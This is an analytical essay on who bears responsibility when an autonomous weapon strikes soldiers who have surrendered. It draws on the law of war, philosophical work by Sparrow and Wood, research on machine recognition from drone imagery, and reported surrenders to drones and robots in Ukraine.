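# Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks someone who has surrendered

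## Surrender, autonomous weapons and the meanings of responsibility

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered. A soldier with a rifle can see raised hands and hold his fire, but a munition that searches for the outline of a tank may strike the tank whether or not its crew have surrendered. If it strikes a crew who have surrendered, responsibility might lie with the person who launched the weapon, its designers, the state that fielded it, or nobody.

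The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the problem its first long treatment in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). He grants that existing machines can tell a tank from a civilian lorry, and asks whether a machine could also tell a fighting tank from one whose crew have surrendered. If it cannot, he suggests, the person who launches the weapon might have to check for surrender instead. He says he remains undecided about whether this works for a weapon that searches for hours or chooses among many targets.

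### Why armies accept surrender

Armies accept surrender partly out of self-interest. Soldiers who expect the enemy to kill them whatever they do have no reason to stop fighting, and they will kill some of the enemy before they die. Sparrow says that accepting surrender saves lives on both sides, and thinks the lives saved on the winning side give troops the strongest practical reason to do it.

In *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, Buchan (2018) derives the rule against attacking people who have surrendered from two principles that usually conflict, military necessity and humanity. Military necessity allows only violence that helps to win the war, and killing people who have left the fight does not help. The principle of humanity forbids killing them whether or not it helps. The rule is fairly recent. Roman commanders could kill or spare the defeated as they pleased,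 and medieval knights owed mercy to other Christian knights but not to common soldiers. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, was the first attempt to codify the rule, and by about 1900 most legal writers regarded it as binding custom.

The custom works only while soldiers believe the signal. Feigned surrender is a standard case of perfidy, which means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects you, intending to betray that trust. Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Camouflage and decoys remain lawful because they do not exploit anyone's respect for the law.

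*The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes how perfidy affects later surrenders. In Iraq in 2003, fighters in at least two ambushes pretended to surrender, then opened fire on US Marines as they approached. Afterwards, American soldiers became much more willing to shoot Iraqis who did not follow the expected steps. In Sri Lanka in 2001, the army reported many dead Tamil Tigers and very few prisoners, which its chief explained by saying that the Tigers mixed suicide bombers in with those surrendering. He had his own reasons for giving that explanation, so it is weak evidence of what happened. It is still plausible that each false surrender makes later honest ones more dangerous.

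### What the law protects

Lawyers call a soldier who is out of the fight *hors de combat*. Under Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which bans attacks on such people, the term covers anyone in the enemy's power, anyone too wounded or sick to defend himself, and anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

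The treaty does not list the signals that count as surrender. Buchan finds that most military manuals that address the matter accept laying down weapons and raising hands, but that they disagree about the white flag, which the United States treats as a request to talk. According to Sparrow, tank crews by convention surrender by reversing the turret, opening the hatches, and standing on or beside the vehicle. Jasutis and colleagues similarly describe the crew pointing the main gun away and climbing out. Retreating does not count as surrender, and an attacker generally has no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before firing.

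Article 41 forbids attacking a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. The words "should be" prevent an attacker from escaping the rule by choosing not to look. But the drafters did not specify who must do the recognising. This presumably seemed harmless in 1977. Artillery and mines had long allowed people to attack without seeing their targets, but in an ordinary surrender the soldier holding the gun could also see the raised hands.

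Buchan fills the gap by considering whether a reasonable combatant in the same circumstances would have noticed the surrender. A soldier attacking at speed and at night may reasonably miss it. A commander who has the enemy pinned down may have to use binoculars or night-vision goggles, if he has them and there is time.

When the weapon is autonomous, it is unclear whose circumstances determine whether a surrender "should" have been recognised. If they are those of the person who launched it, who is far away and cannot see the target, then perhaps nobody "should" have recognised the surrender, and the protection shrinks as armies buy weapons that detect less. If they are those of a soldier standing where the weapon is, the surrender was obvious and the strike broke the rule. The second reading fits the purpose of Article 41 better, because the first would let an army escape the obligation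 by its choice of equipment, but the wording does not require it. The customary version of the rule, which also applies in civil wars, is less helpful still. It mentions only people who "are recognized" as out of the fight so, taken literally, it would give no protection against a weapon that recognises nobody.

Sources also disagree about whether surrender needs someone to accept it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, defines surrender as a unilateral act by which soldiers clearly show the enemy during battle that they intend to stop fighting, after which nobody may attack them. The US military manual adds that it must be feasible for the other side to accept the surrender. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition because Article 41 does not contain it.

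A munition cannot take prisoners, so if surrender requires a captor, nobody can surrender to an autonomous weapon, and the weapon would not need to recognise attempts to surrender. Sparrow thinks we should resist that implication. An incident from the Iraq war shows how the argument can go wrong even when people control the weapon. The crew of a US Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents wanted to surrender, a military lawyer advised that men cannot surrender to aircraft, and the crew killed them. Buchan agrees with another scholar, Adam Roberts, that the advice was "dogmatic and wrong".

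Russian soldiers in Ukraine have since surrendered to drones. In the procedure Jasutis and colleagues describe, the soldier raises his hands in view of the drone, the Ukrainian operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and it then leads him slowly to Ukrainian troops. These cases are good evidence that a soldier can surrender to an aircraft. But a person was watching through the camera each time, so they don't show that surrender would work when nobody is watching.

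Under a separate prohibition, a commander can break the law before anyone has tried to surrender. Article 23(d) of the 1899 and 1907 Hague Regulations bans declaring that no quarter will be given, meaning that enemies who surrender will not be spared. Article 40 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* bans ordering that there be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, and conducting hostilities on that basis.

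### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, is the fullest recent account of these weapons. Its definition is close to the one Sparrow took from the US Department of Defense. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors matches a target profile, which is a generalised pattern such as the shape, heat signature, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The launcher (here, the commander or operator who authorises the release) therefore does not choose the particular object that the weapon will hit, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike.

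This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines qualify, and the ICRC describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The close-in defence guns that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles also qualify, at least in the modes where they fire without a further command. So do some loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find something to attack, though in many designs an operator still chooses the target. Sparrow adds an older American example, the Mk 60 CAPTOR, a mine that released a torpedo at submerged enemy submarines. It was unlikely to hit anyone who had surrendered, because a surrendering submarine normally surfaces first.

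Autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense. A missile that steers itself, or locks on to a target a person has already chosen, falls outside the definition.

According to the ICRC, militaries typically use such weapons only against objects like missiles, radars and warships, and in the majority of cases only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC gives no counts to support "majority" and "almost all". It also has an interest in describing practice this way, because it wants a treaty and presents the limits it proposes as based on current practice. It reports that militaries are now widening the kinds of target and the situations in which they use these weapons, and are investing in swarms,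 artificial intelligence for targeting, and loitering munitions for attack.

The ICRC is most worried about weapons that target people directly. It argues that using such a weapon may amount to denying quarter if the weapon cannot recognise surrender, depending on the circumstances, and especially if an army uses many at once. Whether it does also depends on what the ban on denying quarter requires, and Sparrow sets out two readings without choosing between them. If commanders must keep surrender possible, using a weapon that cannot recognise it is hard to defend. If the ban only forbids deliberately preventing surrender, a commander who wishes the weapon could recognise it has arguably complied.

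### One vehicle, two launches

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the arguments. It involves a crewed armoured vehicle and a munition whose sensors detect the vehicle's shape and heat but not what the crew are doing.

In version one, the launcher is watching the vehicle and releases the munition at it at 15:57. In version two, the launcher releases the munition at 06:00 to attack any vehicle of that type within a 10 km by 10 km area, and the munition spends the day searching. In both versions, the crew genuinely surrender shortly before 16:00 by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on top with raised hands. The munition strikes at 16:00. We assume for now that nobody could have called the munition back.

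In both versions, the surrender had not yet happened when the munition was released, so no check at that moment could have revealed it. But in version one, the person launching the munition could see which vehicle it would strike and that the crew had made no move to surrender, and had to predict only the next three minutes. In version two, the person launching it at 06:00 had nothing comparable to observe. They had to predict what would happen over ten hours and a hundred square kilometres, and this vehicle may not yet have entered the box. Sparrow would describe the munition as on a "tight leash" in version one, where it has little time and choice between release and strike, and on a "long leash" in version two, where it has much more of both.

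Version one is a borderline case of an autonomous weapon. If the munition had locked on to a vehicle that the launcher designated, the ICRC would not class it as autonomous. In this version, therefore, the munition searches a small area for anything matching its target profile, and the watched vehicle is the only match there.

The example uses an armoured vehicle because it is about the least controversial target on land. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because their legal status is less likely to change between activation and strike. That reasoning doesn't extend to a tank's crew, who can go from lawful targets to protected persons within seconds by surrendering.

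A defence lawyer would surely argue that the munition attacked the vehicle and that the crew's deaths were incidental. Buchan notes that an attack on something else may lawfully cause incidental harm to surrendered soldiers, provided the harm is not excessive. The argument seems strained, though not absurd, when the crew are standing on the target and their surrender has taken the vehicle out of the fight.

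### Five senses of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for the crew's deaths can mean several things, and the answer may depend on which one is meant.

The thinnest sense of responsibility is causal. The launcher helped to cause the deaths by releasing the munition, and the designer (those who specified, built, trained and tested it) helped to cause them by making a weapon that could not detect raised hands. The munition was also a cause, as a rockfall can be. Being a cause of the deaths does not imply having done wrong.

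Responsibility can also mean having the task of preventing harm, as a lifeguard is responsible for swimmers before anyone gets into difficulty. Sparrow's proposal uses this sense, asking whether it is plausible to give the launcher the task of determining whether a target has surrendered. The nearest legal equivalent is the duty to verify, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that they may attack the target. Giving someone a task makes sense only if that person can carry it out, and the ten hours in version two make that harder.

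A person can perform the task properly and people may still die, so whether that person is to blame is a separate question. Sparrow imagines a ship that signals surrender when a torpedo is already heading towards it. If the ship was a legitimate target at launch and gave no sign of being about to surrender, he regards the sinking as a tragedy for which the person who authorised the launch bears no moral responsibility. He also sets out an argument, without quite adopting it, that soldiers who made every reasonable effort to check for surrender may deserve no blame, even though they violated a moral obligation never to attack a surrendered enemy.

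Criminal guilt requires more than blame. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to kill a soldier who has surrendered, but prosecutors must also prove a mental element, meaning what the accused knew or intended. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon could be careless enough to deserve blame and still not be guilty of that crime.

A person or body can owe compensation without being personally at fault. For example, a state may have to pay for what its forces did even if no individual soldier deserves punishment.

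These distinctions matter most for the claim that nobody is responsible. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone ought to be answerable for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being answerable. As Sparrow reports the argument, the person who launched the weapon did not make its choices, and the machine cannot be held morally responsible. Even if that is correct, it establishes a gap in blame, and perhaps in guilt, but does not show that nobody had the task of checking or that nobody owes the families anything.

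More than one of the possible answers could therefore be right at once. The launcher may be responsible, having chosen to release a weapon that could not recognise surrender. So may the designer, who decided in advance what the weapon would treat as a target and what it would ignore. The state may have to answer for the strike because it fielded the weapon and the launcher acted on its behalf. Or nobody may be to blame, because no person chose this strike on this crew and the machine that selected them cannot be blamed.

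## Why a weapon may fail to recognise surrender, and what might prevent it

Who deserves blame for the crew's deaths depends partly on why the munition failed to recognise their surrender. In the example, it could not detect the surrender because its sensors register only a vehicle's shape and heat. If the manufacturer added a camera and software that looks for raised hands, the munition would have to detect the vehicle and the people on it, identify what the people are doing, assess whether that means surrender in the circumstances, and allow for the possibility that they are pretending.

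A weapon could be good at each of these tasks and still be poor at recognising surrender. If it got each one right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 81 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, and real errors would probably cluster, since smoke that hides a soldier's rifle may also hide his hands. But the example is a reason for caution when a manufacturer quotes a detection rate.

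### Where recognition can fail

Detecting potential targets is the easiest part of the task. In 2015 Sparrow was pessimistic about machine vision in general and expected machines to struggle to recognise surrender for perhaps several decades, but he thought software could already identify particular military objects. He suggested that it might even find infantry by treating every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm as an enemy soldier. But a soldier who has put his rifle down at his feet and raised his hands still fits that rule.

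An autonomous weapon can spare someone who is surrendering only if it detects the surrender. With a tank crew, that means detecting which way the turret is pointing, whether the hatches are open and the posture of the people on top, possibly from a moving aircraft in bad light.

Software may describe a scene correctly and still be unable to tell whether anyone is surrendering. Tanks sometimes travel with the gun pointing backwards, and crews climb out to rest or to mend a track, so neither is a sure sign of surrender. A soldier taken by surprise may raise his arms to surrender while still carrying his weapon, according to the ICRC commentary that Jasutis and colleagues quote, so software that requires him to drop it would miss his surrender. They also describe a disputed incident at Goose Green, in the Falklands War. Some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, a British lieutenant and two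 soldiers went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender, and Argentine fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not, so identifying the flag correctly would not have been enough to establish who was surrendering.

Sparrow argues that, because the signals vary between countries and types of unit, recognising surrender ultimately means recognising three intentions. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He intends the enemy to see this. He also intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. Sparrow includes the last intention because surrender is what philosophers call a performative, an act that brings about the thing it expresses, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. If the soldier means it, the signal itself turns him from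 a lawful target into a protected person, which a private wish to stop fighting could not do.

Feigned surrender is another difficulty. If a weapon always spares people with raised hands, a crew could raise theirs whenever it came near and resume fighting once it left. Sparrow accepts that software might notice a crew opening fire immediately after the weapon broke off its attack. But if the same crew raised their hands again, the weapon would need strong evidence that both surrenders were false before attacking them. Transmitting video to people who could later prosecute the crew might deter some cheating, but not if the weapon has no communications link and the crew destroy it.

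Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks critics ask too much of autonomous weapons. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), published in the *Texas National Security Review*, he points out that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker does not have to work out what a soldier secretly wants. The recognised gestures also tend to leave the soldier unable to fight, at least for the moment. Wood concludes that a machine needs to recognise patterns like dropped weapons and raised hands, and that machines can do this reliably.

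Wood seems to be right that recognising an honest surrender does not require mind-reading. Sparrow's own analysis supports him, because a soldier with the third intention is trying to be hard to misunderstand. But the soldier is trying to be clear to a human being, who can understand a shout, a shirt on a stick or a written message without having seen that particular signal before. Article 41 contains no list of gestures that would excuse a weapon's failure to detect others.

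A weapon could deal with false surrenders by sparing everyone who appears to surrender. If it was mistaken, the attacker would miss a target and perhaps suffer some casualties later, but the crew in the example would live. An army might not accept that trade-off, and the choice of how cautious to make the software falls largely to the designer.

### How reliable a weapon should be

Soldiers also miss surrenders, so a weapon that sometimes misses them is not obviously worse than a soldier. Sparrow sets out three standards the weapon might have to meet.

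The lowest standard, which Sparrow calls the empirical standard of human warfighters, requires the weapon to recognise surrender about as well as soldiers do in practice. This suits a consequentialist, who judges the rules of war by how much harm they prevent. If soldiers attacked ten of every hundred people who surrendered to them, and a weapon in the same role attacked eight, using the weapon would save two. Sparrow says the roboticist Ronald Arkin defends this standard eloquently, though Arkin was writing about the general requirement to target only combatants.

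The calculation assumes that the weapon replaces soldiers. If an army uses cheap munitions to make attacks it would otherwise not have made, more people may be killed while surrendering even if the error rate is lower. The result also depends on which soldiers the weapon is compared with. Pilots fly first-person-view drones into targets using live video, and according to an ICRC film about drones, the cheap analogue cameras on many of them make it hard to be sure of the target, especially at night. Software might recognise surrender as well as such a pilot but much less well than an infantryman twenty metres away.

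The reasonable expectation standard is more demanding. It requires the weapon to recognise surrender as well as soldiers would if they made every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy had surrendered, an effort real soldiers often do not make. Sparrow associates this standard with Kantian and other deontological ethics, in which the rule against attacking people who have surrendered expresses a duty owed to each of them. On that view, sending a machine does not reduce the duty.

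Sparrow's third standard requires weapons to be nearly perfect. It relies on the earlier argument that a soldier can be blameless and still violate an obligation never to attack the surrendered. We forgive people's failures because their senses and attention are limited, but nothing obvious limits how good a machine could become. No amount of testing can prove that a system will never fail, so the standard does not require absolute perfection.

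Sparrow does not choose between the case for near perfection and the case for reasonable expectation, though he calls the first more contentious. It does seem weaker, because while the lack of a limit on how well future machines might perform is a good reason to keep improving them, it is less clear why that should rule out a present machine that already does better than a conscientious soldier.

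Wood would make the standard depend on the weapon and the mission. He compares infantry clearing a trench, who can see and hear that an enemy is badly wounded, with a pilot strafing the same trench, who cannot. The law judges each by the information reasonably available to him, and Wood thinks a weapon's distance and sensors should likewise determine what we can expect of it. A poor sensor would then limit where an army may use the weapon, but would not make the weapon itself unlawful. This makes sense for a single deployment, but it raises again the worry that armies could escape the rule through their choice of equipment. Wood partly answers this in a note, where he accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy soldier would be impermissible. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need some minimal means of recognising who is out of the fight, unless the army uses them in a way that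 avoids the problem, such as for single strikes.

Wood's main example concerns civilians. A commander can destroy an urban headquarters with a bomb, which would kill the five to ten civilians who usually work there, or send in a small armed drone that sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle and would kill three to five. Wood argues that the commander would normally have to use the drone. The example is persuasive within its limits, but surrender complicates it, because the bomb gives nobody time to surrender, while a drone moving from room to room will meet people with their hands up and has to respond to them.

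### What machines can recognise now

Target detection has improved a lot since Sparrow wrote. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, a tool called Vezha automatically spots enemy targets across roughly 50,000 drone video streams and helps Ukrainian forces find thousands of potential targets each month. But the number of targets found doesn't show how often the tool is wrong, or whether software could recognise that a target is surrendering.

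Part of the difficulty is that people are harder to detect from above. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that when researchers applied standard object detectors directly to drone images, the performance of Cascade R-CNN fell by 50 per cent compared with its results on ground-level photographs, and that of Faster R-CNN fell by 30 per cent. Both detectors date from the 2010s, and training on aerial images would help, so these figures do not describe a current weapon. A problem that is harder to fix is that a person seen from a great height may occupy only a few pixels, which may not show where his hands are.

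*Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) measured how well a system could match a person in drone footage with the same person filmed from the ground. The system's first choice was correct 36.0 per cent of the time with the drone at 10 metres and 15.9 per cent of the time at 15 metres. These are not error rates for recognising surrender, because identifying an individual is a different and probably harder task than identifying a posture, but the extra five metres of height made a large difference to accuracy.

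The research closest to what a weapon would need to recognise surrender is action recognition, in which software labels what a person in a video is doing. *Beyond the Horizon* (2025) describes the datasets that researchers commonly use for drones, which range from Drone-Action, with 240 clips of 13 outdoor actions, to UAV-Human, with 67,428 video sequences of 155 actions. UAV-Human is less varied than its size suggests, since *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) counts only 119 people in it. Models may also struggle with camera angles that were missing from their training footage, a problem that *UAV-OVO* (2026) addresses.

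Researchers usually score these models by top-1 accuracy, the proportion of clips for which the model's top prediction is right. This is a poor guide to safety. If surrender were one of 155 equally common actions in a test, a model could miss every surrender and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. A useful test would report separately how often the software missed real surrenders and how often it wrongly detected surrender. It would also need to include smoke, darkness, realistic camera heights and people using signals that the designers had not anticipated.

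Soldiers too badly wounded to fight, whom Article 41 also protects, may be unable to signal at all. The most relevant work comes from rescue robotics. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes robots built for a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team trained its software partly on images of mannequins and volunteers made up to look injured, at first using about 50 "victims" and later about 500. It still had difficulty classifying severe bleeding reliably with two of its methods, so it trained a separate classifier for it. These robots were looking for casualties to help them, in much better conditions than a munition would have.

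There appears to be no public test of whether a machine can recognise surrender, though armies or manufacturers may have run tests without publishing the results. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists basic signs of surrender among the things that AI could learn to detect, and says these problems range from easy to difficult. But its worked example is software that finds red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. That is much simpler than recognising surrender, because a red cross always looks roughly the same.

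Wood also has thin evidence for his statement that some existing weapons already recognise gestures of surrender. He cites two accounts from 2015 of what South Korean sentry guns are "claimed" to do. Detection has improved enough that much of Sparrow's pessimism about machine vision is out of date, but no published measurement supports either his doubts or Wood's confidence about recognising surrender itself.

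### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Several reports from Ukraine describe soldiers surrendering to machines. In each case the important question is who noticed.

The best-documented case took place in Kharkiv Oblast in the summer of 2025. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* relays the account of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. An aerial drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines hit the entrance of a Russian dugout. As another ground robot approached, two surviving soldiers held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written in Russian that they wanted to surrender. The operators saw it and used a small Mavic drone to lead the men to a place where they lay down. Ukrainian infantry then moved in. The brigade announced the operation on 9 July but did not give its exact date.

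People therefore recognised this surrender, through cameras. *'Robots don't bleed'*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, adds that the pilot was miles from the front line. It quotes the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, who doubts that fully autonomous weapons belong on the battlefield and says that "the final decision must always be made by a human". The case is also a problem for Wood's list of gestures, because software trained on raised hands and dropped rifles might well have missed a cardboard sign.

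In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot armed with a machine gun. Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, describes a video in which they leave a shelter with raised hands, walk towards the robot, take off their equipment and lie down. The video came from the manufacturer, DevDroid, and nobody has independently verified it. Kohlmaier places the event near Pokrovsk, while the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places what is apparently the same event near Lyman, on another part of the front. Kohlmaier describes a human operator at a safe distance, and the Lowy Institute calls the vehicle remotely piloted. The robot had AI-supported target acquisition, but neither account suggests that software recognised the raised hands.

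*Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (Euromaidan Press, March 2026) reports that Russian soldiers on the Huliaipole front heard a machine gun nearby and surrendered, unaware that it was mounted on a robot. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. The only source is an officer of the 131st Separate Reconnaissance Battalion, who does not say how many surrendered.

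The claims about which surrender was first are hard to reconcile. The brigade says its 2025 operation produced the first capitulation to robots, a claim CNN's reporters say is hard to corroborate, while the Lowy Institute says the January case was probably the first surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. The total number of such surrenders is also unclear. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that more than 100 Russians laid down their arms over the winter because of unmanned systems. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, says Ukraine's "I Want to Live" surrender hotline arranged more than 4,000 surrenders through drone guidance. The figures may cover different periods and count different things, and each comes from the Ukrainian government, which wants Russians to believe that surrender is safe, or from outlets repeating its claims.

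None of this is evidence that a machine has recognised a surrender. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that people still operate most of these ground robots remotely, and that their autonomy mostly covers narrow tasks like highlighting enemy positions for the operator.

### Whether anyone can surrender to a machine

The cases do help with the separate question of whether a soldier can surrender to a machine that cannot take him prisoner. The US view that a surrender is valid only if the enemy can accept it makes sense in some situations. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of soldiers who fire an anti-aircraft gun at one plane and raise their hands seconds before another attacks. The second plane's crew cannot realistically land to take them prisoner.

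In *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), the American military lawyers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte reject the idea that surrender to an aircraft can never count. They argue that a drone operator who acknowledges a surrendering soldier and leads him away has enough control over him for the surrender to be valid. They compare the drone to a lone infantryman sent to bring a group of surrendering Russians back to his unit. Few people would say that those Russians remain lawful targets until they reach the unit. The drone need not be armed, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic.

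The Kharkiv case supports the view that soldiers can surrender without a captor on the spot. Otherwise, the two men with the cardboard sign would have remained lawful targets until the infantry arrived, even while they followed the Mavic drone as instructed, which is hard to believe. But the argument from control depends on the drone having an operator. When a munition searches for targets alone, nobody is there to acknowledge a soldier's surrender or tell him where to go.

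A better argument for that case is that Article 41 separately protects people in the enemy's power and people who clearly express an intention to surrender. If surrender only counted once the enemy had control of someone, the second protection would add little. So it seems that a soldier can gain protection from attack before anyone is able to take him prisoner. A machine can also hold fire, but Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte point out that an army relying on drones alone would struggle to meet its duties to feed, shelter and treat prisoners.

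Sparrow raises a practical problem with this answer. He thinks that soldiers who surrender to an autonomous weapon with no troops nearby may rightfully rejoin the war after waiting a reasonable time. Armies might then come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous. The soldiers would lose their protection if they fought again, but by then the munition might have run out of fuel. This problem doesn't seem to justify killing people who are surrendering, but it does give armies a reason to keep troops or an operator within reach.

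### Four remedies

Sparrow considers four ways to avoid relying on the weapon to recognise surrender. Each gives up something that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

**Human permission for every strike.** In the example, the munition could send an operator a picture just before 16:00, and the operator would see the crew standing on the vehicle. The Ukrainian systems work roughly this way. The operator has to approve every strike, because a weapon that requests approval only in doubtful cases will attack without it when its software mistakenly detects no surrender. But the weapon then needs a working link and must wait for an answer. RAND notes that jamming, weather and terrain can interrupt radio links, and that a fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed but limits the robot's range and may be cut. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can operate without such links and faster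 than people can decide. Sparrow adds that a weapon needing permission for each attack is no longer autonomous by the usual definition. Human approval may also add little protection if the operator has a blurred picture and three seconds to answer.

**Restricted targets or munitions.** The engineer John Canning was an early advocate of restricting autonomous weapons' targets or munitions. The most restrictive version allows these weapons to attack only other uncrewed systems, which have nobody aboard to surrender. However, the weapon would have to tell uncrewed tanks from crewed ones that may look the same, and it would have far fewer uses.

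A weapon could instead attack only forces that are firing. Similarly, Wood recommends that in civil wars, where fighters and civilians look alike, a weapon hold fire until a person does something violent. Sparrow expects that soldiers would soon learn to stop firing when such a weapon was near, which would be lawful. Making the enemy stop firing has military value, but the weapon could not attack units that were moving into position. There would also still be some risk to people who surrender, because a crew can surrender a minute after firing.

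Canning also suggested attacking weapons instead of people, and imagined machines that destroy rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts that this is practical. A blow strong enough to disable a tank's gun may kill the crew, and a hit on a naval gun may put a hole in the ship. "Non-lethal" weapons such as rubber bullets and gas do not solve the problem, because they sometimes kill and because people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with them at all.

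Soldiers could carry a surrender beacon, a device that transmits an agreed radio signal when they want to surrender. A radio signal is much easier for a machine to recognise than a gesture. Sparrow thinks that armies might fit beacons to ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, where they would also help people surrender to human forces. He finds it harder to imagine every infantry unit carrying one, and thinks it wildly implausible that militias would.

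The greater problem is legal. A beacon removes the need to recognise other signals only if soldiers without a working beacon remain lawful targets. The weapon might then kill the crew in the example because a blast had broken their transmitter, even though anyone watching could see their raised hands. Sparrow notes that such a policy might conflict with the ban on denying quarter, but he leaves open whether a designer would have done enough by making the weapon respond to beacons. False signals would also be very easy to send and might quickly destroy trust in the system.

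*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes emblems that sensors can read, but also proposes that weapons recognise surrendering and wounded people from their condition. This would move the burden from the people needing protection to the attacker. It is fairer to someone without a transmitter, but it brings back the recognition problem that beacons were supposed to avoid.

Sparrow considers confining autonomous weapons to particular domains the most promising option. The CAPTOR mine was in effect confined in this way, since it attacked only submerged submarines. A submarine surrenders by underwater telephone, or by surfacing and flying a white flag while the crew go on deck or take to the boats. Ships use flags and lights, which machines can already interpret fairly well. Sparrow thinks software might even recognise the usual signals of a tank crew, though it would still have trouble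 with false signals.

He also includes combat between aircraft, arguing that pilots have no widely agreed way to surrender. That may not be a sufficient reason. Wood, following the ICRC commentary, mentions waggling the wings, and Jasutis and colleagues suggest that a pilot might announce his surrender by radio, jettison his weapons and lower the landing gear. They agree that no universal standard exists, but a pilot who did all of this would surely have expressed an intention to surrender. The lack of a convention makes surrender in the air rare and difficult to recognise, but not impossible.

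The main drawback of confining these weapons is that it excludes the places where armies now have most reason to use them. Sparrow thinks surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry and irregular fighters in cities and jungles. The Ukrainian surrenders happened in dugouts, shelters and tree lines, and at least in Kharkiv the two men survived because an operator could read their sign.

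## The case for holding the launcher responsible

If a weapon cannot recognise surrender and nobody will be watching when it strikes, as the operator was in Kharkiv, the launcher has to do the looking beforehand. Sparrow thinks that this is sometimes good enough. His argument has four steps:

1. Somebody must check whether the target has surrendered.
2. The launcher can check before releasing the weapon.
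3. Little can change between the release and the strike.
4. The task can therefore be the launcher's, and the weapon need not be able to do it.

The first step is hard to dispute. An attacker who never checks will obey the ban on attacking surrendered soldiers only by luck.

The second step is true only in some conditions. Sparrow has in mind a weapon that chooses among a few targets that someone is already observing directly. The observation also has to be good enough to show a surrender. A launcher who sees a tank-shaped patch of heat on a screen is observing the tank, but he cannot tell whether anyone is standing on it with raised hands. He might rely on someone closer, as artillery crews rely on forward observers. The observer would then have to do part of the checking, and the launcher would have to make sure that the observer had done it.

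The third step requires a very fast weapon or a short range, so that what the launcher last saw is still a good guide to what the weapon will hit.

An autonomous weapon's inability to recognise surrender is not in itself a reason against using it, if the person who launches it can check for surrender first. We already accept this for ordinary weapons. A bullet cannot recognise surrender, so we expect the person with the rifle to look before firing.

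### The torpedo

Sparrow supports the argument with the example of torpedoes. Navies have long used "dumb" torpedoes, and some modern ones are "fire-and-forget" weapons that home in on a ship with their own sonar. Either kind may spend several minutes in the water. Sparrow cites unclassified figures suggesting that the American Mk 48 ADCAP could run for up to forty minutes against a target at maximum range, and that several other navies have heavy torpedoes that could run for about thirty.

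In Sparrow's example, a ship surrenders after a torpedo has been launched at it. The torpedo cannot detect the surrender signal and nobody can call it back, so it sinks the ship. Sparrow calls this "a tragedy, but not a war crime". He excuses whoever authorised the launch only if, at the time, the ship was a legitimate target and had given no sign that it wished to surrender or, "perhaps", that it was about to. He sees no ethical problem in the torpedo's inability to recognise the surrender, though we might wish that somebody could have aborted the attack.

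Sparrow writes as a philosopher and leaves legal questions to lawyers, so "not a war crime" is more a moral judgement than a legal opinion. The judgement is plausible, because if the officer looked, saw a ship that was still fighting and fired, it is hard to name anything he should have done differently.

However, a delay of forty minutes is hard to reconcile with the claim that little can change before the strike. Suppose a crew in combat has one chance in a thousand of surrendering in any given minute. The chance that it surrenders within *t* minutes is then 1 − 0.999^*t*, which is about 0.3 per cent for three minutes and 3.9 per cent for forty. The rate is invented, and real crews do not surrender at a steady rate (a crew whose ship has just lost its engines is much more likely to surrender). But the launcher's check is clearly worth more when the weapon takes less time to arrive. If Sparrow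 is right about the torpedo, he should also be right about a munition that arrives in three minutes.

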